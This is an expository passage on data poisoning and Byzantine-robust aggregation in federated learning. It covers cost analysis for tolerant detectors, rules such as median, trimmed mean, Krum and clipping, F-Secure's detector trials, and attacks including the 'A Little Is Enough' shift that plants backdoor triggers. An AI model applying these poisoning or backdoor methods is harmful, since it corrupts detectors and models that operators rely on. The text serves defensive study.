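Accidental contamination may be common. Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 image and text data sets used to test anomaly detectors, in which the median share of anomalies was 5%. Deliberate poisoning is probably much rarer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise utilities to consider its low base rate before accepting more false alarms.

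### Deciding whether the cost is worth paying

Let p be the probability that the training data are poisoned, K the extra cost of the tolerant detector when they are clean, and B the amount it saves when they are poisoned. The tolerant detector has the lower expected cost if pB > (1 − p)K, that is, if p exceeds

p\* = K/(K + B).

On NSL-KDD, for instance, DUAD lost 2.4 points of F1 with clean data and gained 10.4 at the highest contamination. If F1 reflected the operator's costs, DUAD would be the better choice whenever p, the probability of that contamination as opposed to clean data, was above 2.4/12.8, or 19%. But F1 doesn't account for the cost of a false alarm or a missed attack, so an operator should estimate both.

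Suppose a utility is choosing between the weighted absolute loss and the weighted Cauchy loss. The false alarm figures come from the smart-meter study, and the other assumptions are hypothetical:

- With clean data, the Cauchy loss causes about seven extra false alarms a year. With poisoned meters, it causes about two.
- Investigating a false alarm costs $500.
- After poisoning the data, thieves under-report consumption by 100 watts on each of 120 meters. At the study's price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the utility loses 120 × 0.1 × 24 × 0.12 = $34.56 a day.
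- The ordinary detector misses this theft all year, which costs $12,614. The tolerant one catches it after 30 days, which costs $1,037.
- If the data are clean, both detectors catch theft equally well.

K is then 7 × $500 = $3,500. B is the $11,577 saved on theft minus $1,000 for the two extra false alarms, or $10,577. The break-even probability of poisoning is 3,500/14,077, or about 25% a year. Few utilities would consider poisoning that likely, so the Cauchy loss would not be worth its cost here.

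The answer depends on the prices. The last column of the next table replaces the theft with an attack that would cost $1 million more if the detector missed it.

| Cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability, theft | Break-even probability, $1 million attack |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5.8% | 0.07% |
| $500 | 25% | 0.35% |
| $1,000 | 42% | 0.70% |

An operator rarely knows p, but only needs to judge whether it is above or below the break-even point. If that point is 0.35%, an average of one poisoning attempt every 286 years is enough to justify the tolerant detector. A tolerant method that adds no false alarms on clean data, as the weighted Huber loss did, has a K near zero and is worth using if it gives any protection.

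The formula treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for accidents. An attacker, however, may be more likely to poison a detector that is easy to poison. The operator should then use a separate probability for each detector and compare the two expected costs. In the example with $500 alarms, suppose the chance of poisoning is 30% with the ordinary detector but 5% with the tolerant one. If we count only theft after poisoning and the extra false alarms, the ordinary detector would cost 0.3 × $12,614 = $3,784 a year. The tolerant one would cost slightly less, at 0.05 × ($1,037 + $1,000) + 0.95 × $3,500 = $3,427.

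## Robust averaging of models in federated learning

The defenses described so far assume that one operator holds all the training records. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each train on their own records and send only the resulting model, or a change to a shared model, to a central server. The server combines these into a global model and sends it back. WithSecure's *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* lists the advantages: models are usually much smaller than the data behind them, sensitive records stay with their owners, and the clients do some of the computing. But the server can't inspect the training records. It can only examine the models it receives and choose how to combine them.

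### How one client can control the average

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes a typical round of training. The server sends the current parameters θ to n clients. Each client computes a gradient on a random batch of its own data. This vector has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server combines the n vectors into a single vector F and takes a step of size α the other way:

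θ_new = θ − αF.

In other versions, clients train for longer and send whole models, but the server still has to combine n vectors into one.

The simplest choice for F is the plain average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single client can then make F equal any vector U. If the other clients send x₁ to xₙ₋₁, the client sends

nU − (x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁),

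and the average is exactly U. A weighted average has the same weakness as long as the client's weight isn't zero.

A Byzantine client may send the server anything, because of a fault or an attack. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in 1982. Blanchard and colleagues assume that f of the n clients are Byzantine, and that these clients work together and have access to the server's rule and every honest client's vector. The contamination fraction is then f/n, counted in clients rather than records. An attacker who can only poison a client's data, for instance by sending chaff through its network, has less freedom, because the client's software still computes the gradient correctly from the poisoned data.

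### From records to model updates

The server has to estimate the centre of a set of points when some of them are bad. The median, trimming and the search for a compact subset all apply, but having far more features than points makes the problem much harder. Even the small image classifiers in the experiments described below have about 80,000 and one million parameters, and there are only 51 clients. The MCD needs more records than features, so it can't handle such data directly. Spectral filtering avoids an error that grows with the number of features, but it requires knowledge of how honest points vary.

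Models trained on honest clients will also disagree when the clients run different programs, as an office laptop and a database server do. The central server can't look at the clients' records to find out whether an unusual model comes from an unusual client or a malicious one.

The two fields use similar estimators, but their citations don't show that one grew out of the other. Blanchard and colleagues relate their work to fault tolerance in distributed computing, and neither they nor the 2019 attack study discussed below cites the ANTIDOTE paper. A 2020 study of a federated anomaly detector at the security company F-Secure does cite ANTIDOTE, alongside Blanchard and colleagues, as an example of robust aggregation.

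### Four rules and five clients

Suppose five clients each send one number. Four honest clients send 8, 10, 11 and 15, which average 11, and a Byzantine client sends 100. The plain average of all five is 28.8. Four robust rules do better:

- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of each parameter separately: Fⱼ = median(x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ).
- The **trimmed mean** drops the b largest and b smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2b.
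- The **geometric median** is the point z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖. ANTIDOTE centres its traffic data with the same estimator, under the name spatial median.
- **Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, gives each vector a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It returns the vector with the lowest score.

| Rule | Byzantine clients tolerated | Limit for five clients | Result in the example |
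|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | 0 | 28.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than n/2 | 2 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | Up to b | 1 | 12 |
| Geometric median | Fewer than n/2 | 2 | 11 |
| Krum, f = 1 | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | 1 | 10 |

Krum scores each number by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The number 10 has the lowest of the five scores, 1² + 2² = 5. The number 11 has the next lowest score, 10, and the Byzantine client's number has a score of 85² + 89² = 15,146.

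Krum leaves out distant neighbours because two Byzantine clients could exploit a score that included them. One would send a vector far from the others, which drags the average of all the vectors toward it. The other would send that average, which has the smallest sum of squared distances to the whole set. A server could instead look for the n − f vectors closest together, much as the MCD looks for a compact subset. With 12 Byzantine clients among 51, however, it would have to compare about 159 billion subsets, while Krum needs only the 1,275 pairwise distances.

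As with the breakdown point, tolerating f clients only means that the damage is limited. Krum's guarantee also requires honest vectors to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. With 12 Byzantine clients among 51, the typical distance between an honest vector and the true gradient must be less than 1/23 of the gradient's length, according to the formula of Blanchard and colleagues. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good solution, so this condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that Byzantine clients can then use the noise to bias the result.

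*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies Krum to tolerate any f below n/2 by ignoring one fewer distant vector when computing each score. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared error of a similar variant by 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest vectors' average squared distance from their own mean, which measures how much the honest clients disagree. When f is 12 of 51 clients, that factor is 8.7.

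### F-Secure's process-launch detector

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested robust aggregation on an anomaly detector that learns from thousands of computers. It monitors process launches, events in which one program starts another. If p(A, B) is the share of launches in which program A starts program B, p(A) the share that A starts and p(B) the share in which B is the program started, the score is, apart from some smoothing constants,

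p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B)).

A low score means two common programs rarely occur together. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, gives the example of Microsoft Word starting the Windows command shell. Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the shell, but this combination is rare and a strong sign of a phishing attack.

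Each client sends the server its count for every pair of programs. The server adds up the counts, computes the scores and sorts them into ten categories. Category 1 contains the most ordinary 90% of launches, and category 10 the most anomalous. The attacker wants a malicious launch to end up in a low category. A targeted attack inflates the count for that launch's pair of programs. An indirect attack adds many unrelated rare launches, which lowers the thresholds between categories.

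Marchal and colleagues used models from 3,149 clients from one day in September 2020 and five target pairs that normally belonged to category 6 or 7. They compared simple addition with the median, the trimmed mean and weight normalisation, which scales each client's counts to add up to 1 and then trims 10%. Their trimmed mean removes only the largest counts, because most clients have a count of zero for most pairs. The table shows how many of the five targets a targeted attack moved to category 1 or 2. The last column gives the average change in category for common pairs when there was no attack.

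| Aggregation | One attacking client | Five attacking clients | Ten attacking clients | Change on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Weight normalisation | 4 | 5 | Not tested | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 5 | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean, 30% | 2 | 5 | Not tested | 0.96 |
| Trimmed mean, 50% | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.92 |

Ten clients, 0.3% of the total, defeated a rule that should tolerate attacks from almost half of the clients. They succeeded because the server took the median over only the clients that reported a pair. Only one to five honest clients had reported each target, so the attackers needed a majority of a very small group. The one target that withstood five attackers was the pair that five honest clients had reported.

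Attackers would need 1,575 of the 3,149 clients to control a median over all of them, but the median would set the count to zero for every pair that fewer than half of the clients had seen. The detector then couldn't distinguish a rare legitimate launch from one that had never occurred.

Robust aggregation did little against the indirect attack. With simple addition, the attack moved four of the five targets to category 4 and the fifth to category 5. With the median, all five ended up in category 4. Many of the injected pairs came only from the attacking client, so taking the median left their values unchanged.

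The clean-data column measures what the detector loses because honest clients differ. With the median, common pairs changed by almost a full category on average, and a few changed by as many as five categories. A change from category 6 to category 1 has the same effect as a successful attack.

Marchal and colleagues got better results by removing suspicious models before adding up the rest. They described each client's model by 18 numbers, such as the share of its launches in each anomalous category, and fitted an elliptic envelope to models from honest clients. Scikit-learn implements the elliptic envelope with the MCD and a distance cutoff. So a robust covariance estimate may work in federated learning after all if the server first reduces each model to a few well-chosen features.

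The envelope detected every poisoned model from a single attacker. When the attacker divided each targeted attack among 50 clients, the envelope missed one of 250 poisoned models across the five targets. On clean data, common pairs changed by only 0.14 categories on average.

These results have two limitations. The tests against targeted attacks used a strict setting that wrongly rejected 6.1% of honest models, while the tests against the indirect attack used a looser one that wrongly rejected 0.1%. Marchal and colleagues also designed the features with both attacks in mind, and their simulated attacker didn't try to stay inside the envelope.

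In a three-month trial with the looser setting, the envelope rejected 0.05 to 0.2% of about 40,000 models a day. Of 20 clients whose models it rejected repeatedly, five were servers running maintenance tasks and two were undergoing penetration tests. Rejecting the servers' models makes their ordinary behaviour look more anomalous, which is the usual drawback of discounting rare but legitimate data.

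### Small shifts within the honest spread

F-Secure's clients differed greatly, which made robust aggregation harder. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that it can also fail when all clients draw their data from the same source. Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker's clients compute honest updates from their own data and use them to estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each parameter among all clients.
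2. The attacker chooses a small number z.
3. All the attacker's clients send the same vector, with μⱼ + zσⱼ for every parameter.

The attacker doesn't need to see any honest client's update. Each value also lies within the honest clients' range, so the server faces the same problem as with inlier poison, where two explanations fit the same data.

To choose z for the trimmed mean, the attacker counts how many honest clients must lie beyond the planted value to form a majority with the Byzantine ones. With 24 Byzantine clients among 50, a majority is 26, so two honest clients are enough. If the values are normally distributed, about 4% of them, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z can be as large as 1.75.

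Krum fails because honest vectors with many parameters lie far apart. If the d parameters vary independently with standard deviation σ, two honest vectors are typically σ√(2d) apart. A Byzantine vector that is one standard deviation above the mean in every parameter is equally far from a typical honest vector. The Byzantine vectors are identical, so the distances between them are zero and they get the lowest scores.

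Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers with 51 clients. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 59.6% without an attack. The table gives the approximate accuracy when 20% of the clients were Byzantine and z was 1. The Bulyan rule uses Krum to select candidates and then takes their trimmed mean.

| Rule | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 33% |
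| Bulyan | 29% |
| Krum | 20% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the planted vectors. If 20% of clients shift a parameter by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. With many clients and normally distributed values, the median would move by 0.32. The trimmed mean in these tests keeps the values nearest the median, so it discards honest values on the far side, keeps all the planted ones, and would move by 0.51. Krum moves by the full standard deviation if it selects a planted vector.

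These estimates agree well with a separate test in which Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations reduced accuracy to 28.4%, and a shift of 1 reduced it to 20.9%, close to the results for the trimmed mean and for Krum.

The attack can also plant a backdoor. With 24% Byzantine clients and z = 0.2, models trained with the three robust rules misclassified 81 to 95% of photographs with the trigger pattern, while the model trained with the plain average misclassified only 7%. The plain average is still unsafe, since one client can control it with an extreme vector. In another test, on handwritten digits with z = 1, the model trained with the plain average learned the backdoor completely.

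### Momentum, clipping and bucketing

The rules that Baruch and colleagues defeated judge each round separately. A small shift in one round looks like noise, but honest noise changes direction from round to round while the attack keeps pushing the same way. In 2021, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed using this difference. Each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient g:

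m_new = βm + (1 − β)g.

If the noise is independent between rounds, momentum multiplies its standard deviation by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23 for β = 0.9. A constant shift of one standard deviation then becomes a shift of 4.4 standard deviations, which a robust rule can detect. An attacker who knows about the momentum can reduce the shift to fit the narrower spread, but then does less than a quarter of the damage per round. Momentum doesn't reduce lasting differences between clients, because those, like the attacker's shift, point the same way in every round.

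The same proposal includes centred clipping. The server starts from a reference vector v, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull it:

F = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

In the five-client example with v = 10 and τ = 5, the clients' pulls are −2, 0, 1, 5 and 90. Clipping reduces the 90 to 5, so the result is 10 + 9/5 = 11.8, compared with the honest clients' average of 11. No client can move the result by more than τ/n, which is 1 here. Huber's function limits distant readings in the same way. Several Byzantine clients can still pull in the same direction, and a small τ also limits honest clients whose data are unusual.

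The same three researchers developed bucketing for clients with different data. The method shuffles the clients, averages their updates in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Suppose that of ten honest clients, six send 0 and four send 10. The average is 4, but the median is 0, so the four clients have no effect on it. If the server pairs the clients at random, the median of the five pair averages is 5 in about 95% of pairings.

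The drawback is that one Byzantine client in ten now spoils one pair in five. Larger groups make honest averages more alike but reduce the number of Byzantine clients the server can tolerate.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the best Krum scores, which wastes less honest data than choosing one vector, but Blanchard and colleagues couldn't prove in 2017 that it was robust. The 2022 work on momentum proved robustness for a modified version. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) proves it for MultiKrum itself and connects the problem to robust estimation of a mean.

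Differences between clients are still a main concern. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) builds on a penalty that grows with the square of the distance up to a cutoff and then stays flat, so distant vectors have no influence, as with Tukey's function. The paper cites the momentum and bucketing proposals and a textbook on robust statistics. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) studies the problem in language models and cites several other 2026 studies of clients with differing data.

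As with inlier poison, no rule can remove this difficulty completely. If nine clients send 0, one sends 10 and exactly one is Byzantine, the honest average could be 0 or 1.1, so any rule's result may be off by at least 0.55. The possible error grows in proportion to the difference between the clients' values.

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptive aggregation with remote attestation, in which a device proves that its software is unaltered. The traffic classifier reached an accuracy of 91.3% without an attack, but this figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to robust aggregation or to differences between clients. Attestation can stop an attacker from replacing a client's training program, but a client with genuine software will still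 learn from chaff that the attacker sends through the network the client monitors.
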